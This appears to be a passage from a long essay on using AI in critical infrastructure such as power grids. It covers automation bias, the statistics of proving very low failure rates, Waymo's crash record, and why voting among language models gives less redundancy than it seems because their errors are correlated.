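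### Carnegie's resilience agenda

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study, points out that power grids and telephone networks are coming to need AI, which itself needs data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. This could be serious after a blackout. If the AI assistant that helps to restore the grid runs in a distant data centre, it may be unavailable until the grid is working again. Operators would need either a local copy with its own generator or a plan for restoring the grid without it.

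Pendleton and colleagues also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which leaves fewer chances for a person to step in or reverse course. They compare the situation with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, a decision that has left them struggling with cyber threats ever since. They want established methods for reducing the risk of new technology applied now to AI in critical infrastructure. They argue that investment in AI can still pay for resilience measures, and that changing course will become prohibitively expensive once operators have built the models in.

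The timing argument is persuasive for architectural decisions, such as whether a control system can run without the cloud. It is weaker for details, because nobody yet knows which controls will suit the models of 2030.

### What governments advise

Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, the United Kingdom, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand had given much the same advice a year earlier. Their *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) tells operators to understand the particular risks of AI, check that they have a good reason for using it in operational technology, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and fail-safes. It advises against letting large language models make safety decisions. It also recommends designs in which the control network sends data out to the AI without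 giving it a standing connection back in.

Guidance on agents is newer and narrower. In October 2026 three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published practices for preventing and responding to incidents with highly capable agents. The TechRadar commentary points out that these are written mainly for organisations that train or evaluate such agents, and only possibly for companies that deploy them. It also objects that the document's definition of an incident omits cases where an agent follows an attacker's hidden instructions. The commentary's author works for a company that sells incident response, but the gap is real for a utility, which is far more likely to deploy an agent or be harmed by one than to train one. Later that month NIST issued design tenets that, according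 to Tsipursky, support giving each agent its own identity and permissions.

Thapa and colleagues find that guidance of this kind may call for human oversight without specifying how an operator should log evidence, escalate a decision, switch to the fallback or quarantine a model while the plant keeps running.

### Whether people can take over

All of this advice assumes that a person can notice when the AI is wrong and do its job when it stops working. Psychologists have tested the first assumption for decades, with discouraging results. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without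 it. When the aid gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

Experts are better at catching an AI system's mistakes, but they still miss too many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists classified 82 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 per cent when it was wrong. The least experienced classified 20 per cent correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

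The North American blackout of August 2003 showed the same weakness in a real control room. The alarm software at an Ohio utility stopped working without warning, and for more than an hour the operators took the lack of alarms to mean nothing serious was wrong. Lines kept failing, and about 50 million people lost power.

Suppose again that 30 of every 100,000 recommendations from the grid assistant are bad and that operators ask for one a minute. That makes about 158 bad recommendations a year. Operators who caught 90 per cent of them would let about 16 through. If they did no better than the most experienced radiologists, they would let through about 86, so human review would cut the risk by less than half.

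Skills may decay as well. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28 per cent before its introduction to 22 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics could account for part of the drop. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that they could still fly fairly well by hand but had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and what to do next. If the same is true in a control room, operators may be slower to work out which breaker to open, even though they will remember how to open it.

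The strongest reply from defenders of bounded deployment is that people should no longer be the main safeguard against errors a program can detect. In the same example, an automatic check that missed one in 1,000 bad switching plans would let one through about every six years, provided the errors were of a kind it could check, such as overloaded lines. People would then review plans only for other kinds of errors.

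Training helps too. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had people supervise a simulated life-support system with an automated aid. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though the training did not eliminate the problem. Airport security routinely inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images to keep screeners alert. A control room could plant errors in the same way, and could schedule shifts without the assistant so that operators stay in practice. Both measures cost money every week, while the benefit may not come for years, and managers will be tempted to drop them when the assistant has been doing well.

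Some systems, such as a grid with millions of batteries and solar panels, could become too complex for anyone to run by hand at full output, however well they had practised. Operators would then have to provide only the minimum service by hand or fall back on a second, simpler automatic system, such as a fixed table of routes for the telephone network. They would still need grounds for trusting that second system.

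Containing a failure also takes time. If a car fails to detect a pedestrian two metres ahead, nobody has time to take over and a rollback can't undo the collision, so the car's makers still have to show that such failures are extremely rare.

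## Can the required failure rates be shown by testing and use?

The most direct way to show that the cars meet a required failure rate is to run them and count the failures. People who would base trust on measurement think a long enough record can justify it, but critics doubt that anyone can collect one. Who is right depends mostly on how low the required rate is.

### How long a failure-free test has to last

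Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). A tester who wants to claim that λ is below some limit r has to make the alternative implausible. If λ were r or higher, the chance of a clean run would be at most e^(−rt). The tester can claim 95 per cent confidence once that chance is down to 5 per cent:

e^(−rt) = 0.05, so t = −ln(0.05)/r ≈ 3/r

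To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below r per hour, it must run for about 3/r hours without failing. For 99 per cent confidence, it must run for 4.6/r hours. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multipliers for the safety levels of IEC 61508. If the system fails once during the test, the time needed for 95 per cent confidence rises to 4.7/r hours.

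| Claimed failure rate per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one system | With 10,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months | 18 minutes |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 30 hours |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 34 years |

These times assume that the systems run day and night. Even so, showing that aircraft meet the requirement in the last row would take 10,000 aircraft flying continuously for 34 years, all with the same software.

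Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation for a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight. They found that testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system, about 114,000 years with ten, and 114 years with 10,000. They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies. A single failure also gives a very poor estimate of the rate, so a proper test would take even longer.

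### Why removing faults does not shorten the test

Reliability growth models extrapolate from how fast repairs improve a system, so they might seem to reduce the testing needed. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from Nagel and Skrivan, who had removed bugs one at a time from six programs and recorded how often each version failed. One program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair, 11 per cent after the second and 0.08 per cent after the sixth.

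Butler and Finelli fitted a curve on which each repair divides the failure probability by about four. At that rate, the program would need 23 repairs to reach their target of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. But a fault can be repaired only after it causes a failure, and the 23rd would cause one on average once in 107 trillion inputs. At 10 inputs a second, that takes 340,000 years. For the other five programs, the wait for the last repair would be between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even these estimates are optimistic, because they assume that a curve fitted to six points still holds at a failure probability 275 billion times lower than the last one measured.

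A slower system helps, but testing it could still take decades. For a system that gets one input a minute, like the grid assistant, the same program would need 17 repairs to reach 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. Finding the last fault would take 42 years, even if the tests ran 1,000 times faster than normal operation.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in tests of a real command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining faults rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Removing one of those barely improves the system, and a careless repair could easily do more harm than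 the fault.

### What a clean record predicts

People who depend on a system want to know whether it will work next year, which is a slightly different question from whether its failure rate is below a limit. Littlewood and Strigini answer it for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. If the system has run for t₀ hours without failing, then

chance of another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

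If an observer with no prior opinion of a system sees it run for 1,000 hours without failure, there is only an even chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failure. To be 95 per cent sure of the next 1,000, the observer would need to have seen 19,000 failure-free hours. Even odds of a billion failure-free hours would require having already seen a billion. The formula depends on how one represents having no opinion, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that changing this cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

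An observer who already has good reason to expect high reliability can claim more. One source of such reasons is the developer's record. If all n of a developer's earlier products reached the required level, and the observer again started with no opinion, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the chance that the next product falls short is still 1 in 12. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the new product is like the old ones and that somebody knows the old ones succeeded.

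Formal proof can also provide evidence that software is reliable. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini knew of no software for which proof gave practically complete assurance, but proofs about the small seL4 kernel have since come much closer to providing it.

Combining these sources works better than using any one of them, but not dramatically better. For example, an observer who can test a system for only 1,000 hours, and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

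Ultra-reliable systems may still exist. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly kept within a limit of 3 minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. They claim that engineers who had built such a system would not know they had done so until people had used it for a very long time. I think the arithmetic makes this hard to dispute for a requirement of 10⁻⁹, but many useful requirements are far less strict.

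### Where testing is enough

For a system that acts only when called on, the same calculation gives 3/p demands without a failure to support a failure probability of p, or about 3,000 demands for one failure in a thousand. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a power company that volunteered to test a reactor's protection system with 5,000 simulated emergencies, slightly more than the 4,603 needed for 99 per cent confidence. The test could support the claim because both sides accepted that the simulated emergencies were realistic and that they could tell whether the system had responded correctly.

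The target was modest because the reactor had other protection, including a simple backup with no software. British nuclear guidance of the time also told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. A claim at that limit can be tested, since 30,000 demands without a failure would support it.

Fast simulation lets testers demonstrate lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers would wait about 16 months on average for the first failure of a system that just met their target. They were not very hopeful about this approach, because systems that receive inputs so rarely usually take longer to produce each answer, and someone also has to decide whether the answer is right.

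The telephone network is easier to test than most. Supporting a limit of one bad change in 365,000 takes about 1.1 million changes without a bad one, or three years of live operation at 1,000 changes a day. A simulator that handled ten changes a second could finish in 30 hours, and a program could check whether each change had cut anyone off. But the result would hold only for failures that the simulator can reproduce. The test would miss an oversized file that crashes the software around the AI, for example, unless the engineers had simulated that software too.

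### What driverless taxis have shown

The other way to collect hours quickly is to run a large fleet, and driverless cars are the best test case so far. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, estimated that these cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability on deaths and injuries. It concluded that test-driving alone could not supply this evidence before release. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the study's estimate that demonstrating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles would take 275 million miles without a death, which again follows the 3/r rule.

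Waymo has now driven about that far. It reports 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026, up from just over 220 million (Waymo, 2026) three months earlier. The company drove these miles as a commercial taxi service, so Kalra and Paddock were right that the evidence would come after release.

Evidence about crashes arrives much sooner than evidence about deaths because crashes are so much more common. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, read the RAND results as requiring about a million miles to show that driverless cars crash no more often than human drivers. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, whoever was at fault:

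| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Crash with any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row represents about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance. Three is a small number, but a crash rate as high as the human one could not plausibly have produced so few. The 95 per cent upper limit for three events in 271.3 million miles is about 0.029 per million miles, still 86 per cent below the human figure.

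These are the company's own results, and its staff wrote the peer-reviewed study behind the method, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), but other evidence agrees with them. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crashes across all driverless operators without using mileage, and finds a pattern consistent with Waymo's large reductions in junction crashes and single-vehicle crashes. Anyone can also download Waymo's mileage and crash list and repeat the calculation.

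There is strong evidence that these cars injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the same kinds of street, but the evidence on deaths is much weaker. The US death rate was 1.34 per 100 million miles in 2022, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), and a fleet would have to drive 224 million miles without a death to support a claim that its rate is lower. Waymo has driven farther than that, but its record includes a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a row of vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but the crash still counts in a comparison that ignores fault. One fatal crash raises the required distance to about 354 million miles, and two raise it to about 470 million.

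The national rate is only a rough comparison, because it includes motorways and counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. Waymo itself considers its mileage too low to draw a separate conclusion about deaths.

Showing a lower failure rate takes proportionally more miles. To show that its cars were ten times safer than the 2022 average, Waymo would need 2.2 billion miles without a fatal crash. To show that they met the aircraft figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour, at an average of 25 miles an hour, it would need 75 billion, about 280 times what it has driven. Human drivers at that speed are involved in roughly 3 deaths per 10 million hours, which is outside the ultra-reliable range. That standard is fairly low, so a fleet can come close to demonstrating it by measurement.

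The evidence is also weaker for some cities and driving conditions than the overall figures suggest. Waymo reports 100 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta because it had none there in 8.6 million miles. By the 3/r rule, those miles only rule out rates above 0.35 per million, which is higher than the local human rate of 0.22. Average human drivers would have had about a 15 per cent chance of having no such crashes over the same distance. The overall comparison excludes motorways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and includes only cities with no appreciable snow.

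The arithmetic also treats each mile as an independent trial, although every car in the fleet may share the same fault. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at junctions at about the same time, and the company suspended its service. A crash rate does not measure that kind of failure, which could delay ambulances and so do more harm than a few minor crashes.

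### Whether the evidence survives a change

The 271.3 million miles combine driving by every software release, because dividing the record would leave too few miles for each. At the pace of early 2026, about 17 million miles a month, Waymo would have to drive for 13 months without a fatal crash or a software change to support the claim about deaths for a single release. It relies on a safety case and its own tests to approve each new release. The pooled record is therefore mainly evidence that Waymo's approval process works, and only indirectly evidence about the current release.

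The conditions of use can change as well as the software. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as those in the record. Their example is a program with a hidden maintenance mode that a rare combination of inputs switches on. A customer could record years of use without failure, then move the program to a new site where that combination occasionally occurs and see it fail regularly. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software did not depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

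Taken literally, this requirement would rule out nearly every claim about a system in ordinary use. A less demanding version is possible for modest targets. Suppose that a share s of future inputs is of a kind the record does not cover, and assume the worst, that the system fails on all of them. If its failure probability on familiar inputs is at most r, then

overall failure probability ≤ (1 − s) × r + s

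If r is one in 1,000 and s is one in 10,000, the total is only about 1.1 in 1,000. But if r is one in a billion, the same unfamiliar inputs could make the total 100,000 times higher than r. A claim of ultra-high reliability therefore requires near-certainty that nothing about the use has changed, while a claim of one failure in 1,000 can hold despite some novelty.

A new weather feed could affect every answer the grid assistant gives, which would make s equal to 1 and the old record nearly useless as a guarantee. Pan and colleagues therefore want engineers to retest everything affected by a change to the model, its documents or its tools.

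Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, notes that the usual calculation needs each trial to be independent of what came before, which is a problem for an assistant that remembers earlier conversations. A reactor protection system can meet this requirement by returning to the same initial state after every demand. Engineers could do the same for the grid assistant by clearing its memory after each request, though this would make it less useful. Ladkin also requires that testers detect every failure. If they know that they catch half, they can double the estimated failure rate, but a type of failure that they never notice can make the estimate worthless.

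### Carrying confidence to the next version

Littlewood and Wright show that the simplest policy after a failure, which is to repair the system and repeat the original test, can be too lenient. Suppose the reactor system must pass 4,602 demands, their figure for 99 per cent confidence under a slightly different calculation. If it fails on the 1,000th demand, it should have to pass another 5,635, because an early failure is a sign of poor quality. If it fails on the last demand, another 2,033 would be enough. A company that could keep retaking the same test would eventually pass it, even with a bad system that it never repaired.

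Littlewood and Wright prefer a rule based on the chance of future failure-free operation, under which a failure always makes the next test longer than the last. Both rules leave out the benefit of the repair, which is cautious, but they also leave out the possibility that the repair made things worse, as Littlewood and Wright admit. This second omission matters more when the repair consists of retraining a neural network.

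Later work allows for doubt about the new version. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-Based System Is Replaced by a Thought-to-Be-Better One* (Littlewood, Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2020) combines the old system's record with the assessors' confidence that the new one is an improvement, and makes pessimistic assumptions about everything else. As a simplified illustration, if assessors are 95 per cent sure that the old version's failure rate is below r, and 90 per cent sure that the new version is no worse, they can be at least 85 per cent sure that the new version's rate is below r. The doubts add up over successive updates, so ten updates with a 1 per cent doubt about each would also reduce the minimum confidence from 95 per cent to 85.

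A short new test can then show that an update is unlikely to be disastrous. If the new version runs without failing for 0.3/r hours, a tenth as long as the original test, the chance that its failure rate exceeds 10r falls to at most about 1.2 per cent. The 90 per cent figure is the weak point, because assessors of a retrained network must rely mostly on the developer's tests.

Insurers have a similar problem when driverless cars move to a new city, because they must set a price before the cars have a long enough record there. Actuaries handle this with credibility weighting, which averages the old and new claim rates and gives the new rate more weight as miles accumulate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) applies the method to such changes in operating conditions. The method suits insurers better than regulators, because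 an insurer can raise the price next year if the first estimate was too low, but a regulator has to decide whether people may ride in the cars in the meantime.

For modest reliability claims, engineers can avoid much of this difficulty by repeating the whole test after each update. The grid assistant would have to handle 30,000 requests without a failure to support a claim that it fails at most once in 10,000 requests. That would take about three weeks at one request a minute, or much less time on a simulated grid, provided that somebody can check the answers.

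Even this would be out of reach for systems that change themselves. Pan and colleagues would treat each update that such a system retains as a repair, giving it a version number and testing the system again. If the assistant updated itself every night, each version would answer only 1,440 requests, enough to support a failure probability of about one in 480 if all the answers were right. Its operators could make a stronger claim only by letting it change less often or testing each night's version on many more simulated requests before the morning shift.

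## Can reliable systems be built from unreliable AI components?

Testing can show that one grid assistant fails at most once in 10,000 requests, and redundancy might make the whole system much more reliable. If three such assistants voted on every request and failed independently, two would be wrong together only about once in 33 million requests. At one request a minute, confirming that rate directly would take about 190 years, so the claim would have to rest on the three separate tests and on the assumption that the assistants fail independently.

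The National Academies committee puts its hope in this general kind of system design. It compares the best image classifier's 97 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with the error rate of 10⁻⁹ that safety engineers commonly expect, and concludes that existing machine learning methods cannot close the gap alone. Engineers would have to design systems that meet the required error rate even though their learned components don't. The committee suggests fault detection, extra sensors such as radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), and components that report their own uncertainty. Each of these helps only if it still works when the learned component fails.

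### Why redundancy works for hardware

Physical parts mostly wear out for local reasons, such as a cracked solder joint. Butler and Finelli consider it reasonable to assume that redundant electronics fail independently if the copies sit in separate cases, have separate power supplies, and are isolated from each other and shielded from their surroundings. If each of three copies fails with probability p and the majority decides, the system fails when at least two copies do:

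P = 3p² − 2p³

If p is one in a million per calculation, P is about three in a trillion. At one calculation a second, that gives 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, which is in the ultra-reliable range. Without the assumption of independence, the same three copies could have a failure probability anywhere between zero and about 1 per cent per hour.

Even redundant hardware can fail all at once, because the copies share a design. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Software doesn't wear out, so its faults are all design faults, and three copies of a program fail on exactly the same inputs. The success of redundant hardware doesn't automatically carry over to software, as *An experimental evaluation of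 software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out.

Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed N-version programming to get around this. Separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the programs vote on the result. They hoped that the teams would make different mistakes if they worked separately.

### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Knight and Leveson tested that hope in the 1980s. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system that uses radar reflections to decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the 241 results for each input with those of a carefully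 checked reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. If the programs had failed independently at their measured rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This actually happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once.

Many of the shared mistakes were in geometry. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true once a computer rounds the numbers. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Students at both universities made the shared mistakes, and in questionnaires the students named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

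Difficulty alone can produce this effect, even when the programmers share nothing. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, sets out the explanation that Eckhardt and Lee gave. If b and t are the chances that two components fail on a given case, then

chance that both fail = average of b × average of t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive when both are more likely to fail on the same cases. Suppose three separately built grid assistants are each wrong on 5.5 per cent of requests during storms and 0.5 per cent otherwise, and a tenth of requests come during storms. Each is wrong once in 100 requests overall. Even if their errors are independent within each of these conditions, a majority is wrong about once in 1,060 requests. Assuming independence and using only the overall error rate would predict once in 3,400.

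Avižienis and his former students rejected the experiment, calling its methods a "casual programming process". They objected that 200 tests were too few and argued that a disciplined process would have removed most of the shared faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments that reported failure rates. They also found no evidence that the critics had tested whether programs fail independently. Counting identical faults doesn't test this, because different faults can cause failures on the same input.

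A NASA-led study of 20 programs also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Its team included one of the critics and used methods close to those the critics had recommended. Knight and Leveson clearly have the stronger case on the narrow question they asked. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk), a later paper co-written by another of the critics, still described fault correlation as debatable.

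Voting made Knight and Leveson's programs more reliable. Groups of three failed at a rate of 0.00004, about 17 times less often than a single program. But Knight and Leveson's published figures imply that the groups would have failed roughly 600 times less often if the programs' failures had been independent, so an engineer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the groups' reliability.

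### What shared errors do to a vote

Suppose that three AI models each answer wrongly once in 100 demands. If their errors are independent, the formula gives 0.000298, so the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 demands. Now suppose that with probability 0.1 all three share one outcome, right or wrong, and that otherwise they remain independent. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, use this model of dependence, in which the probability of sharing equals the correlation between the agents' errors. Then

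P = 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.000298 ≈ 0.00127

or about once in 790 demands. Most of that comes from the shared outcomes, which no number of extra models can outvote.

The voter can fail too. With language models it often has to judge whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing, and it may get that wrong. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, add this to the calculation:

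system failure = v + (1 − v) × P

Here v is the chance that the voter fails, and the system's chance of failure can never be lower than v. The last column of the table is calculated for a voter that fails once in 1,000 demands.

| Models voting | Independent errors | Shared outcome with probability 0.1 | Shared outcome and a fallible voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 790 | 1 in 440 |
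| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 500 |
| Unlimited | No lower limit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 |

In this model, voting can reduce a single AI system's error rate by at most a factor of one divided by the correlation, which is ten here. Reducing the error rate from one in 100 to one in a billion would require a correlation below one in ten million.

Some developers assume that errors are independent. Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, calculate that models with a 5 per cent error rate can reach 3.4 errors per million by voting in groups of up to 13. They justify the assumption by noting that each run uses different random seeds and settings, though they also analyse the effect of correlation. If the models shared 1 per cent of outcomes, the error rate could not fall below 500 per million, about 150 times their target.

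Voting can also be worse than using the best model alone, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. Tunctürk and colleagues had three models extract official hazard statements from saved web pages about nine chemicals. The strongest model made no mistakes in 90 runs, and the vote made one. The difference is too small, and the chemicals too few, to show that voting was worse, but the result gives no sign that it was better. They also calculated that if the voting component itself failed on 5 per cent of demands, this would largely erase the vote's advantage over the second-best model.

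### How alike language models fail

Several measurements from 2026 suggest how large the correlation is in practice. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment of 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same small Mistral model, they failed together on 90 per cent of the tasks on which either failed, and the correlation between their failures was 0.916. With that correlation, the three voting models in the worked example would be wrong once in 109 demands, barely better than one model.

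That number may not apply to agents that work separately. In a handoff, the second agent builds on the first agent's output, so it may be repeating some errors rather than making them independently. Bhardwaj and colleagues also warn that correlation figures depend on how often each agent fails, and that this can reverse a comparison between two arrangements.

Their comparisons between models are more informative. Giving one agent a different model significantly reduced the association in all six comparisons. Choosing that model from another vendor brought no further measurable benefit, although they had predicted one. One null result doesn't prove that the vendor never matters, but it has a plausible explanation. Ghanem points out that vendors typically train on overlapping public data, so buying from two companies changes the training procedure more than the training data.

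*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much majority voting improves reliability when models write the programs, using 12 models, 224 problems and five programming languages. Votes among three or five programs achieved only 43 or 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently, and less than 30 per cent when one model wrote all the programs. Five-way voting raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt. The problems were short and contest-style, with precise specifications. If the specifications were ambiguous, more programs might share the same misreading.

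Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using AI to write the programs. They gave the old anti-missile specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On a million further inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected. Geometry was again the main problem, because many programs computed the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle that encloses them. Among the 21 programs that failed on any of the million inputs, 121 pairs failed on exactly the same ones, and 87 of those pairs came from different coding tools.

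Ron and colleagues nevertheless regard N-version programming with coding agents as useful, because having programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for single programs would have been only about 173. Voting still helps if nobody knows in advance which program is the bad one. The experiment used one specification and one program per combination, so the figures could easily differ elsewhere.

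More capable models may make more similar mistakes. Ghanem cites work by Goel and colleagues, who found this pattern after correcting for the agreement expected by chance. A system can still become safer as its models improve. If two models each go from one error in 10 to one in 100 while the correlation between their errors rises from 0.1 to 0.5, they are both wrong on 0.5 per cent of demands, down from 1.9 per cent. But the second model then catches only half of the first one's errors, down from four-fifths.

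Engineers could measure how often components fail together instead of assuming that they fail independently. Bhardwaj and colleagues compute the lowest reliability consistent with the joint failures they measured. For a chain of four agents, more detailed measurements raised that guaranteed minimum from 25 to 41 per cent, which is still far below what critical systems need.

Shared failures can be too rare to observe in testing. Butler and Finelli consider hypothetical programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and an engineer who took this as proof of independence would estimate a joint failure rate several hundred times too low.

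### Sensors of different kinds

A camera and a radar differ more usefully than two language models do because they measure different things. The National Academies committee notes that radar and lidar can work well when camera-based recognition fails, as radar can when the sun is low.

Some conditions impair several sensors at once, and they can account for nearly all of the remaining risk. Suppose that a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000 in ordinary weather, independently, so both miss one in a million. In heavy snow, which covers them both, each misses one in five. If 1 per cent of obstacles turn up in heavy snow, then

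chance that both miss = 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01 × 0.2² ≈ 0.0004

or one in 2,500. A better camera for clear days would make almost no difference. Keeping the car off the road in heavy snow would bring the figure back to one in a million, so narrowing the operating conditions can do more than adding a third sensor.

Sensors on the same car also share a viewpoint, so neither a camera nor a lidar can see a child behind a parked van. If a single neural network combines their signals, its faults affect all of them. A car that brakes when either sensor reports an obstacle misses fewer obstacles than one that waits for both to agree, but it brakes needlessly more often.

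For software, the nearest equivalent to a different sensor is a different kind of check. Ghanem argues that conventional analysis tools and formal proofs can restore independence for the types of fault they cover. A power-flow calculation doesn't share a language model's errors about which line to open, though an outdated map of the grid could still make both wrong.

### Components that abstain

Designers can also use redundancy to detect errors instead of outvoting them. Knight and Leveson describe how the Airbus A310 ran two different programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if the programs disagreed for too long. Railway signals around Gothenburg turned red when their two programs gave different results.

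Two of the models from the worked example are both wrong on about one in 920 demands, a slightly lower failure rate than three models voting. But they disagree on about one in 56 demands, and something else then has to take over.

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) analyses committees of AI validators that approve changes to computer systems. A committee can approve a dangerous change, such as giving a read-only account the power to alter a live system, even when every validator follows the voting rules. Requiring more validators to agree makes this less likely but blocks more valid changes. If three validators must all approve, and each independently abstains on 5 per cent of valid changes, about 14 per cent of valid changes stall.

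A single component can also abstain. In selective prediction, it answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise passes the case on. If the grid assistant answers 3,000 new requests above a fixed threshold without a mistake, the 3/r rule lets us claim with 95 per cent confidence that it is wrong on fewer than one in 1,000 of the requests it answers. Abstention can lower the error rate, but it doesn't make a very low rate easier to demonstrate.

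Conformal prediction instead guarantees that the component will return a set of possible answers containing the right one in at least, say, 99 per cent of cases. For an obstacle detector, engineers take 999 labelled images that the network didn't train on and score each by how badly the network's output fits the true label. They use the 990th smallest score as a cut-off. For a new image, the detector returns every label that scores no higher than the cut-off.

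If the new image comes from the same source as the others, the score of its true label is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. It therefore has a 99 per cent chance of being among the lowest 990. The method works even with a poor network, which returns larger sets. A train could proceed when the set contains only "clear" and slow down when it contains both "clear" and "obstacle".

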